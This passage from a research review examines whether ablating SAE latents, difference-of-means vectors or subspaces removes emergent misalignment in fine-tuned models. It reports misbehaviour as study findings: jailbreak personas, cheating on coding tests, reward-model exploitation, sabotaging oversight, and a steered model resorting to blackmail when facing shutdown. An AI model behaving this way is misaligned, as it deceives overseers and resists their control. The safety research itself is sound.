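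Wang and colleagues' subtraction was negative steering, not ablation. It also pushes the activation away from the toxic persona at tokens where #10 is inactive, and this extra push may be what reduced misalignment. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuned models' misalignment depends on the latent. Testing that would have required setting #10's activation to zero, or to its value in the original GPT-4o, and changing nothing else.

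There is indirect evidence that the fine-tuned models use latent #10. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the fine-tuning domains, and activations on a single evaluation prompt distinguished them fairly accurately. When the team retrained a misaligned model on good data, the activation fell along with the misalignment, although it stayed above its original level in a model trained on insecure code and then on correct health advice.

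The most interesting result is that adding #10's direction to the original GPT-4o, with no other change, lowered the training loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Training can therefore fit bad advice by making the latent more active, which would explain why fine-tuning strengthens a toxic character even when the training examples are only about car maintenance. The result doesn't show that training fits bad advice only in this way.

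Latent #10 can be fairly active without the trait appearing, so either its effect has a threshold or the trait also needs something else. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, 5% bad data was enough to raise the latent's activation substantially while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% on the main evaluation. Wang and colleagues see these cases as a potential early warning.

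By contrast, some models that the team fine-tuned on human-written answers, including harmless ones, gave answers that the judge counted as misaligned, but #10 was hardly active. These models were also rather incoherent, and GPT-4o's misalignment fell below 1% once the team excluded checkpoints that were too incoherent. The team thinks this is probably a different phenomenon. If so, ablating #10 would do little for these models, even though their misalignment scores might be similar to those of a model trained on bad advice.

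### Ablating latents in open models

A partial replication on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, included an ablation. The researchers fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and trained SAEs with 131,072 latents. They then subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's at the last token before the answer. They used the resulting difference-of-means vector only to search the dictionary, listing the 200 latents whose decoder directions were most similar to it.

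To narrow the list, the researchers steered with each latent on 32 questions that offered an aligned and a misaligned answer, and measured how much the probability of the misaligned answer changed. The strongest effects were around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen. The researchers read the text that activated the latents at layer 11 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen, and chose ten latents per model that looked relevant.

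One of the Llama latents responded to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) that tell the model to play an evil version of itself. Steering with it produced plans for a nuclear disaster. Another responded to psychological manipulation. A third responded to requests for nonsense, and a model steered with it suggested folding a paper clip 17 times to make money quickly. The Qwen latents included ones for cruelty, sarcasm and fictional villains such as Sauron. The models, dictionaries and ranking method all differ from those used for GPT-4o, so the overlap with the earlier list is good evidence that the toxic and sarcastic characters are not specific to one SAE.

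The researchers then zeroed all ten latents at the chosen layer of each model and generated 64 answers to each of eight questions. Both models gave misaligned answers significantly less often and stayed coherent, though some misalignment remained. The GPT-4o experiments lack this kind of evidence.

The experiment was very simple, however. It zeroed ten latents at once, so it doesn't show whether any one of them matters much. A stronger test would also zero ten other latents that were about equally active. The original ten also became more active in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, although by less. One loose hypothesis is that chat training suppresses these latents and any further fine-tuning partly undoes this. Fine-tuning with three different random seeds produced fairly similar lists of latents, so the selection at least isn't an accident of one run.

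The dictionary's training data also affected the results. The main SAEs were trained on a mix of pre-training text, chat data and misaligned text, with the last making up about 0.5% of the total. SAEs trained only on pre-training text contained substantially fewer relevant latents than those whose training data included chat. Wang and colleagues succeeded with pre-training text alone, perhaps because their dictionary was 16 times as large. So researchers can build a dictionary without labelling a trait, but whether it contains a useful latent for that trait still depends on the training data.

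### What a label is worth

Latents are appealing in large part because a readable label identifies what an ablation has removed. Wang and colleagues give five lines of evidence for naming latent #10 "toxic persona".

The pre-training documents that activated the latent most in the base model were mostly quotations from morally questionable people. In the chat model, on a public dataset of real conversations, the latent activated most strongly on jailbreaks and on passages that users had flagged as offensive. Among jailbreaks, it activated most on those that give the model a new character to play. Steering with the latent produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Under the logit lens, which compares a direction with the output vector for each token in the vocabulary, the words that the latent promotes most directly included "killing", "assault" and "executions".

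The jailbreak test is the main evidence for the "persona" part of the name. The team took 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions and had OpenAI's o3-mini model judge which ones described a transgressive character in detail. The peak activation of #10 on each prompt distinguished persona jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. The second figure is more informative because a latent that only detected harmful requests could achieve the first but would have trouble telling one kind of jailbreak from another.

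Three of the five lines of evidence describe the text that activates the latent, and only the steered answers and the logit lens show its effect on the output. The logit lens is unreliable. For the "sarcastic advice" latent, it gives "align", "preferably", "mission" and "compose", none of which suggests sarcasm. Activating text can also be hard to interpret, because the tokens where latent #10 is most active often aren't the ones that sound most toxic.

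What activates a latent may have little to do with what the latent does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two separately in Google's Gemma-2 models. They first use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that a latent most promotes. Its input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. They then take the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

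P = (1 − r/|V|)p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank among all possible next tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without.

A latent rarely has both a high input score and a high output score. One latent with an input score of 0.82 activates on the word "primary" and promotes it according to the logit lens, but its output score is nearly zero. Steering with it moderately has no visible effect, and steering strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Steering with another latent, which has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, makes the model write fluently about someone's hair. Someone who chose latents by reading the text that activates them would tend to pick the first.

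Discarding latents with low output scores improved steering, while discarding the same number at random did not. On AxBench, the filter raised the score for SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at a later one. The AxBench paper had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs, and 0.322 and 0.158 for the difference of means. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the published SAE scores, but their latents already scored higher than those before filtering. The filtered average also seems to leave out the concepts whose latents failed the test, which tilts the comparison with the difference of means slightly in favor of SAEs.

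The output score isn't well suited to traits, because a toxic character shows in the kind of advice a model gives and needn't make "killing" a likely continuation of "In my experience,". Latents in the middle layers, where Wang and colleagues trained their SAE, also tended to score low on both measures. But the general warning still applies to traits. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing latents solely by how closely their activations correlate with a behaviour gave suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks.

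In preliminary work at Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026, *Circuits Updates*) show that a plausible label for a latent can be misleading. They study latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Two are active when a prompt asks for the colour of grass, and both respond to text about green and promote green-related words. Inhibiting one changes the model's answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other leaves it unchanged. The second latent matters for colour codes, and inhibiting it changes the answer when the prompt asks for green's hexadecimal value.

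Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five lookalike latents, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the members of each group from most to least likely to be the effective one. On their scale, 0 means that the right latent always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the text that activates each latent, 0.446 when also given the words that each latent promotes, and 0.355 when a list of the later latents that each one feeds into was added as well. The groups were chosen because their latents looked alike, so ordinary labels are probably better than these scores suggest. But someone auditing a model for a particular trait will often face such a group. In another test, they looked at several latents related to desperation, and steering with only one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort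 to blackmail in a scenario where it faced shutdown. That latent fed into later latents about acting on desperation, while the others fed into latents about discussing it.

Defenders of latents can reply that an experimenter doesn't have to label a latent from the text that activates it, and can instead steer with it and label it from what the model writes. The toxic persona latent had already passed this kind of test, because Wang and colleagues chose their ten latents by their effect on behaviour and only then interpreted them. They also repeated the procedure on the GPT-4o they had trained to cheat on coding tests, and there the labels roughly matched the effects. Steering with a latent for deception was the second most effective way to make the model claim to have found answers that required unavailable tools. The toxic persona latent didn't increase this behaviour, although it did make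 the model more likely to sabotage oversight and to invent facts.

This is a good reply, but it has limits. The colour-code latent had no effect on one question about green and a decisive effect on another, so an experimenter needs to steer on prompts where the fine-tuned trait appears. Steering also tests the effect of raising a latent above its usual activation. A latent can make a model toxic at high strength and still contribute very little at its normal activation. Its label is then right, but ablating it will accomplish little.

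### Descriptions without a dictionary

Since May 2026, researchers have had another way to put activations into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short introduction for general readers, observes that the output of tools such as SAEs still needs interpretation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary text. One language model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. They train the two together to minimise the error

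L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. They report quality as 1 − L/E‖h − h̄‖², which is 0 for a system that always predicts the average activation h̄ and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Their systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the team first trains both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalises the describing model for drifting too far from its starting point. The descriptions generally agree well with SAE latents, but they include many false details. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. They read the descriptions for themes and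 confirm anything important by other means.

They also compared natural language autoencoders with SAEs on a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed preferences such as putting chocolate in recipes. AI agents with natural language autoencoders could work out why the model behaved so oddly without access to its training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed individual quirks, including a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not that exploiting reward models was what linked these quirks.

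The team had trained this SAE on generic text, which contained none of the invented documents. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included them. This limits the claim that researchers can use dictionaries to find a trait before anyone names it. Toxic and sarcastic characters are common in pre-training text, so a large SAE will probably have latents for them. It is much less likely to have one for a trait built around a rare or invented idea, so there may be no single latent to ablate.

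A natural language autoencoder doesn't directly supply an ablation target either, because its output is a paragraph, but it can be used to produce a direction. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the autoencoder's description of its activation at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new rhyme appeared roughly half the time. An experimenter could project out a direction like this instead of adding it, but the experiment tested steering, so it provides little evidence of how well ablation would work.

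Compute is another obstacle. Training a system for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens. Running an SAE on every token of a long conversation takes far less compute. For now, it seems more sensible to use the descriptions to suggest which latents to examine, or as a second check on a label, than to replace a dictionary with them.

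Anthropic itself has moved somewhat away from dictionaries. Its interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down into understandable components, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which Lindsey says makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

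## The case against relying on either target

Anyone who ablates a difference-of-means vector or a single latent assumes that the trait depends on one direction, or at most a few, and that the direction means much the same thing wherever it occurs and however strong it is. Research from the second half of 2026 gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

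Nadaf looked for the directions behind emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it, using contrastive teacher forcing. "Teacher forcing" means giving the model a text to read instead of letting it write one. The model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt. It then reads that answer twice, once under a system prompt that describes the answer's author as reckless and once under a prompt that describes the author as cautious. At each of 24 middle layers, Nadaf averages the activations over the answer's tokens and subtracts the cautious average from the reckless one.

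Twelve questions in each of 24 domains give 288 of these difference vectors, each with 5,120 coordinates. Nadaf uses singular value decomposition to find the four perpendicular directions that together account for as much of the vectors' squared length as possible, instead of taking the usual step of averaging the vectors into one. The combinations of these four directions make up a rank-4 subspace.

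In each domain, the strongest single direction captured only 43 to 50% of the total squared length of the difference vectors. Some of the spread across directions comes from pooling 24 layers and 12 descriptions of the author, so a vector fitted at a single layer would probably miss less.

The subspace also depends on the topic. Nadaf extracted one for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and measured their overlap as the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.0008 for random ones. The average overlap was 0.513, far above chance and good evidence that the domains share something. But medicine and code overlapped by only 0.479, so projecting out the medical subspace would remove less than half the squared length of a typical vector in the code subspace. Ablating a direction extracted from medical answers may therefore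 leave much of the relevant activity in place on coding questions.

### Removal during training and during generation

For the ablation experiments, Nadaf fitted a separate rank-4 subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. If the columns of Q are the four directions at one of these layers, the edit is

h ← h − QQᵀh

This is ordinary projection with four directions instead of one. In one experiment, Nadaf applied the projection at every token throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice and switched it off before testing the model. In the other, Nadaf applied it only while the model wrote its answers, after ordinary fine-tuning had already made the model misaligned.

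| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Subspace projected out during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace projected out during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Finished misaligned model | 27.9% |
| Subspace projected out during generation | 17.7% |
| Random subspace projected out during generation | 28.2% |

Nadaf prevented all the misalignment by applying the projection during training, but applying it to the finished model removed only 36.0% of the misalignment (95% interval 16.6 to 51.9%). The trait apparently depended on the subspace while it was forming, but mostly didn't depend on it afterwards.

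A trait can depend on a subspace more during training than afterwards, because training builds on whatever the model already has. Suppose that the subspace supplies 1 unit of push towards misaligned answers, and that a second route, which develops during training only while the subspace is active, eventually supplies 1.8 units. Blocking the subspace from the start of training would prevent both contributions, but blocking it after training would leave 1.8 of the 2.8 units, or 64%. Ablating the subspace in the finished model would then greatly understate its part in creating the trait.

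Nadaf suggests that the trait may have a second route of this kind, or that projection may be weaker during generation than during training, when it also stops gradients from reaching earlier layers through the four directions. Another experiment slightly favours a second route. Nadaf projected the subspace out of a model organism whose misalignment came from a single steering direction, again only during generation, and found no misaligned answers among 2,800. Projection during generation can therefore be fully effective when a trait has one route, although a model built this way is an easy case.

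Drake and Eberstadt's single direction did rather better on a model that had already been fine-tuned, cutting misaligned answers by more than half. Their model was larger and they edited different layers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they computed their direction from the fine-tuned model's answers, so it could reflect mechanisms that fine-tuning added. Nadaf's subspace comes from the original model and can't include any direction that became relevant only during fine-tuning.

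When Nadaf added the strongest of the four directions to the original model at each of the three layers, the share of misaligned answers rose with the dose and reached 45.4%, more than in the fine-tuned model, while 98% of answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. Adding one direction per layer was enough to cause the trait, even though removing all four per layer didn't stop it. Someone who had run only the steering experiment would probably have expected ablation to work much better than it did.

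### What the zero means

The 0.0% is the most striking number in Nadaf's paper and also the hardest to interpret, because the model didn't learn to give reckless answers in finance, the training domain, either. It gave them to 90.2% of finance questions after ordinary fine-tuning and to none after fine-tuning with the projection. Nadaf had decided in advance that a fall of more than 5 points would count as a failure, and reports this result as one.

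Reckless financial advice may be a small part of the same disposition, in which case nobody could remove one and keep the other. Alternatively, the projection may have left the model unable to portray any bad character. Nadaf didn't test this and says the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. The model learned a harmless task under the same projection, but this is weak reassurance because the score for that task rises automatically whenever answers are more aligned.

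Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, which put the model in conditions it had never met in training. Another possibility is that the model learned to give bad advice when the subspace was empty and went back to giving good advice when the subspace returned. Testing the same model with the projection still on would help to settle this.

The random control is also weaker than it looks. A random four-dimensional subspace holds on average 4/5,120 of an activation's squared length, or less than 0.1%, so removing it hardly disturbs the model. The persona subspace holds much more. Nadaf acknowledges that a fair control would remove directions that the model uses about as heavily as the persona subspace. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace and reused it for all three training runs.

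Other checks gave good results. The subspace partly overlaps with a direction for the model's default assistant character (average cosine 0.565), so the projection might have worked by disrupting that character. But misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf removed the overlap from the subspace before projecting. With the projection, misalignment was also zero after training on reckless sports advice, and 0.024% after a second pass through the financial data, compared with 25.3% without it. Nadaf notes that misalignment did return in a second pass under the softer penalty on latents in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's *BLOCK-EM* (2026).

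These results all come from one model at one size, trained with low-rank adapters, which are small add-on matrices that leave the original weights fixed. Nadaf's own models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the same code with an educational framing did so slightly more often, the reverse of the original finding. The subspace came from a model that had already been trained for chat, so the experiments don't show whether pre-training or chat training created it.

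### Steering during training

Projection during training is different from steering during training. Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller Qwen model away from a misalignment direction throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to the optimiser compensating for the subtraction.

A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose the model fits the bad advice best when its component along the direction is 3. If the experimenter subtracts 4 at every training step, the weights have to supply 7, and they continue to supply 7 after the subtraction stops. If the experimenter adds 4, as in the preventive steering that Chen and colleagues proposed, the weights need to supply only −1. Under projection, the component has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is exactly zero and training does not directly change it.

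### Editing the weights

Nadaf tried several ways to make an ablation permanent by stopping the weights from writing to a direction thought to carry the trait. These had little success.

During fine-tuning, Nadaf filtered the gradient so that the matrices that write to the residual stream couldn't change along the persona subspace. Misalignment was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the filter. Keeping only the changes along the subspace gave 11.5% misalignment. Most of the weight changes that cause the trait must therefore lie outside the subspace. They can still increase activity inside it, because one layer can write to another direction, which a later layer with unchanged weights converts into the persona direction.

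Nadaf also made three edits to models after training. One was meant to separate the standing disposition from the ability to portray a bad author and remove only the disposition, but it weakened the ability at least as much as the disposition. Another subtracted the persona component from a published model's weight change. That component made up just 0.3% of the total, and subtracting it had no useful effect.

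The remaining edit projected the subspace out of the matrices that write to the stream. To test whether this had removed the trait or only hidden it, Nadaf injected the persona direction at increasing strengths and recorded the strength at which misalignment began to return. If the edit had removed something essential, the edited model should have needed a stronger injection than the unedited one. Both responded at the same strength, and when Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it was where it had been before the edit.

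These failures are fairly narrow. All three edits used the same simple method to convert activation directions into weight directions, and Nadaf says the resulting directions overlap with those that matter for misalignment only about as much as chance would predict. The failures were also measured by a margin, the log-probability of a prepared misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, rather than by having a judge read the model's answers. A better conversion might work, but for now a successful ablation of activations gives little reason to expect the matching weight edit to succeed.

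### One vector that steers four ways

A trait may use more directions than an experimenter removes. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) raises the more basic problem that a direction may not have one meaning. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Hewitt takes two more specific claims from Chris Olah of Anthropic: a stronger concept appears as a longer vector, and a combination of concepts appears as the sum of their vectors.

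Hewitt looked for counterexamples in ordinary language models. He used gradient descent to learn a single vector v and four strengths, so that adding v at each strength steered the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. Each strength steered only for its own task. He also learned two vectors that each steer for one task but whose sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

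A model's behaviour can change several times along a single line in the residual stream because the layers that read the stream aren't linear. A neuron can stay inactive until its input crosses a threshold, and other neurons can cancel its effect at higher values.

This is a serious problem for steering, because reducing the component along a direction may not reduce the trait. Suppose a component of 2 along some direction causes sarcasm and a component of 6 causes criminal advice, while 0 and 4 have no effect. Subtracting 4 from an activation with a component of 6 then replaces the criminal advice with sarcasm.

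Projection avoids this problem because it sets the component to 0 whatever its value was, which stops both behaviours. But the experimenter might then report that the "criminal advice direction" has an unexplained side effect on sarcasm, when the direction controlled both behaviours. Mean ablation could be worse, because it would make the model sarcastic on every prompt if the average component were 2.

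Hewitt's result about sums affects projection more directly. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, each steers for its own task, and an activation containing both produces a third behaviour. Projecting out v₂ leaves v₁ in place, so the third behaviour stops and the behaviour that v₁ causes on its own may start. The experimenter can correctly conclude that the third behaviour needed v₂. But an experimenter who had steered with v₂ alone would have labelled it with a different task, so even a label based on steering can be wrong about what a latent does in combination with others.

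The equal-means theorem still holds, but Hewitt's experiments show how far the model's own later layers can be from the linear readers it covers.

It is less clear whether real traits behave like this. Hewitt optimised his vectors to have these properties, and their existence doesn't show that fine-tuning produces such vectors. He anticipates and rejects the objection that they are unnatural, arguing that averages of activations are odd objects too and that vectors learned by gradient descent steer better. He invites critics to define naturalness formally.

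Such a definition might start by asking whether the model reaches the same activations without intervention. Steering can produce activations that no ordinary text would produce, and the model's behaviour on them may be fairly arbitrary. Ablation starts from an activation that the model produced itself, although the result can still be unusual. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but he argues that linearity isn't dependable enough for safety work. A few striking counterexamples are enough to support that argument.

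Wang and colleagues' toxic persona latent may cause misalignment only above some threshold, since it became more active well before any misalignment appeared. If so, an ablation that halves its activity might remove all the misalignment or none of it, depending on whether the remaining activity is below the threshold.

### Neurons as an alternative

Some researchers have returned to the model's own neurons instead of looking for directions. Neurons are the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network in each transformer layer. A neuron computes an activation a and adds aw to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. A latent contributes zᵢdᵢ in the same way, but dᵢ comes from a second network trained to reconstruct the model's activations, while w consists of the model's own weights. Neurons therefore leave no reconstruction error in the MLP's output, and using them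 requires no dictionary or labelled examples.

Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that it is more useful to ask what a neuron adds to the output than what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds the token "John". They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

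*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a similar finding in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, and a judge given a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and estimates that about 90% of the cases in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right,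 difference-of-means vectors and residual-stream latents both come from the part of the model where features overlap more.

The most relevant tests for traits are in the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they performed about as well as trained methods.

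Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, using model organisms with emergent misalignment, hidden triggers, or traits picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours and suggested that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already acquired in pre-training. This fits Nadaf's finding that a persona subspace existed before fine-tuning.

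Neurons also have drawbacks as ablation targets. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons, and a broad disposition is unlikely to depend on fewer. Researchers studying a trait would have to choose a set of neurons, which is much the same problem as choosing a set of latents. Attention layers also write to the residual stream, and MLP neurons don't account for those contributions. Neurons are still a useful check on the other two targets, because their faults have little to do with those of a sparse-autoencoder dictionary or a difference-of-means vector.

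### The case for a modest claim

Defenders of both targets can accept nearly all of these objections and still use the targets. Any ablation will stop a trait if it removes enough. Projecting out all 5,120 directions in Nadaf's model would certainly end its misalignment, but we would learn nothing from it. A successful ablation is more informative when it removes less, so halving misalignment by removing one vector is informative even if the trait also depends on a dozen other directions. A failed ablation of one vector is much less informative, because the trait may depend on the remaining directions.

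However, the claim has to stay close to what the experiment did. Nadaf found that projecting out a certain subspace at three layers removed about a third of the misalignment on a certain set of questions. That holds whether or not concepts are linear, and the remaining two-thirds is a useful measure of what is left to explain. The result doesn't show that the model stores its misalignment in that subspace.

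Simple tools can also be useful without a correct theory behind them. The averages in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed what a model's fine-tuning had been about, and would have done so even if doubling the vector's strength had changed its meaning. Hewitt himself recommends strong evaluations and whatever works best for controlling and monitoring models. A difference-of-means vector or a latent could meet that standard if it performed well in those evaluations.

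How far this reply succeeds depends on what the ablation is for. A partial effect is enough for a researcher testing whether a direction contributes to a trait, but a developer who wants to release the model needs to know that the trait won't come back. A low rate of the trait on ordinary prompts can't establish that. When Nadaf gave the weight-edited model a prompt designed to act as a trigger, its margin rose past the threshold for the return of misalignment. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead. A developer would therefore have to try to bring the trait back, using both triggers and injections of the direction, before treating an ablation as a repair.

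## When one trait is split across many latents

Attempts to bring a trait back can show that an ablation missed part of it, but not why. If the target was a latent, one likely reason is that the dictionary splits the trait across several latents, so zeroing one leaves the others active. How a dictionary splits a trait depends on the dictionary's size and even on its random initialization.

### Splitting and absorption

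Feature splitting is the division of one concept among several latents. For example, a small dictionary may have one latent for mathematics, and a larger one may have separate latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied feature splitting in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They used the task of naming a word's first letter because its answers are unambiguous. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the letter L has two latents, one for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L". This kind of split is fairly harmless, because an experimenter who finds both latents can zero both.

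Absorption is harder to notice. In another of these dictionaries, one latent seems to detect words that begin with S, but it does not activate on "short", where a second latent specific to that word activates instead. The second latent's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the second latent is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. When Chanin and colleagues ablated latents one at a time on "short", this one had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect vanished when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, so it came from the S component.

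The penalty on activation values causes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, both present at strength 1 in the word "short". With one latent for each direction, the activations add up to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, if the general "starts with S" latent stays inactive. Both solutions reconstruct the word perfectly, but the second has the lower loss. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only cases where the main latents are inactive and one other latent dominates, so it probably misses some absorption.

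Those experiments tested spelling rather than dispositions, but a broad trait and its special cases form the same kind of hierarchy. Every answer that recommends fraud is also harmful advice. A dictionary could therefore have a "harmful advice" latent that does not activate on fraud, because the fraud latent already includes the harmful direction. Zeroing the general latent would then leave the fraudulent answers unchanged. Zeroing the fraud latent might stop them, but it would also remove some of the model's knowledge about fraud. Projecting out the general latent's decoder direction should work better than either, since it removes that direction from the activation whichever latent supplied it.

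### What dictionary size changes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares SAEs of different sizes by moving latents between them. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE lacked that information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and now represents it twice. In GPT-2 Small, latents usually improved the reconstruction if their cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the 768-latent SAE, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

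A small dictionary may have no latent for a trait, while a large one may combine the trait with something else. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description needs two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle", which is sparser because only one is active at a time. Zeroing the "blue square" latent then removes blueness from squares but leaves blue circles unchanged.

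To test whether real latents are combinations of this kind, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. This means many latents are partly combinations, but the breakdown is far from complete.

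"The sarcasm latent" therefore means little unless one also names the dictionary. Wang and colleagues' very large dictionary had three main sarcasm latents. A dictionary of 10,000 latents might have one that covers all three, and ablating it would be a different experiment with the same label. Leask and colleagues doubt that any one size suits every purpose and recommend trying several. In an ablation study, doing so would at least show whether a failure came from the trait or from how one dictionary divided it.

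### A trait with two latents

The difference of means doesn't depend on a dictionary, but it also works poorly when a trait is split across latents. Suppose two latents carry a trait, with unit decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.5, 0.866). Half the trait examples have the activation 2d₁ and the other half have 2d₂. In examples without the trait, both latents are inactive and the activation is zero, so the difference of means is the average of the trait examples, v = (1.5, 0.866).

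| Edit | Examples that use latent 1 | Examples that use latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (1, 1.732) |
| Zero latent 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1.732) |
| Project out v | (0.5, −0.866) | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| Zero both latents | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Zeroing latent 1 removes the trait completely from half the examples and leaves the other half unchanged. Projecting out v changes every example but removes the trait completely from none, since each keeps a remainder of length 1 out of an original 2. The remainders for the two kinds of example point in opposite directions, so they average to zero, as the equal-means theorem requires, but they still distinguish one kind from the other.

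How much either failure matters depends on how the model uses these directions. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever the component along d₁ or d₂ exceeds some threshold. Projection cuts the larger of the two components from 2 to 0.5 in every example. If the threshold is 1, projection stops the misbehaviour, while zeroing latent 1 only halves it. If the threshold is 0.4, projection seems to do nothing, while zeroing latent 1 still halves the misbehaviour. The experimenter could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which target is better depending on the threshold, even though the trait is in the same place.

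With more latents, the comparison depends on how similar their directions are. Let n latents each be active alone, equally strongly, in an equal share of the trait examples, and let every pair of directions have cosine c. Projecting out the mean then removes this share of each example's squared length:

c + (1 − c)/n

For the two latents above, projecting out the mean removes 0.5 + 0.25, or 75%, from each example. With ten latents and the same cosine, it still removes 55%, while zeroing one latent clears only a tenth of the examples. Projecting out the mean therefore works fairly well when a dictionary has split one direction into many similar latents. If the ten directions are at right angles, it removes only 10% from each example. The trait is then really ten separate things, and the experimenter has to find all ten with either type of target.

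### Choosing latents by attribution

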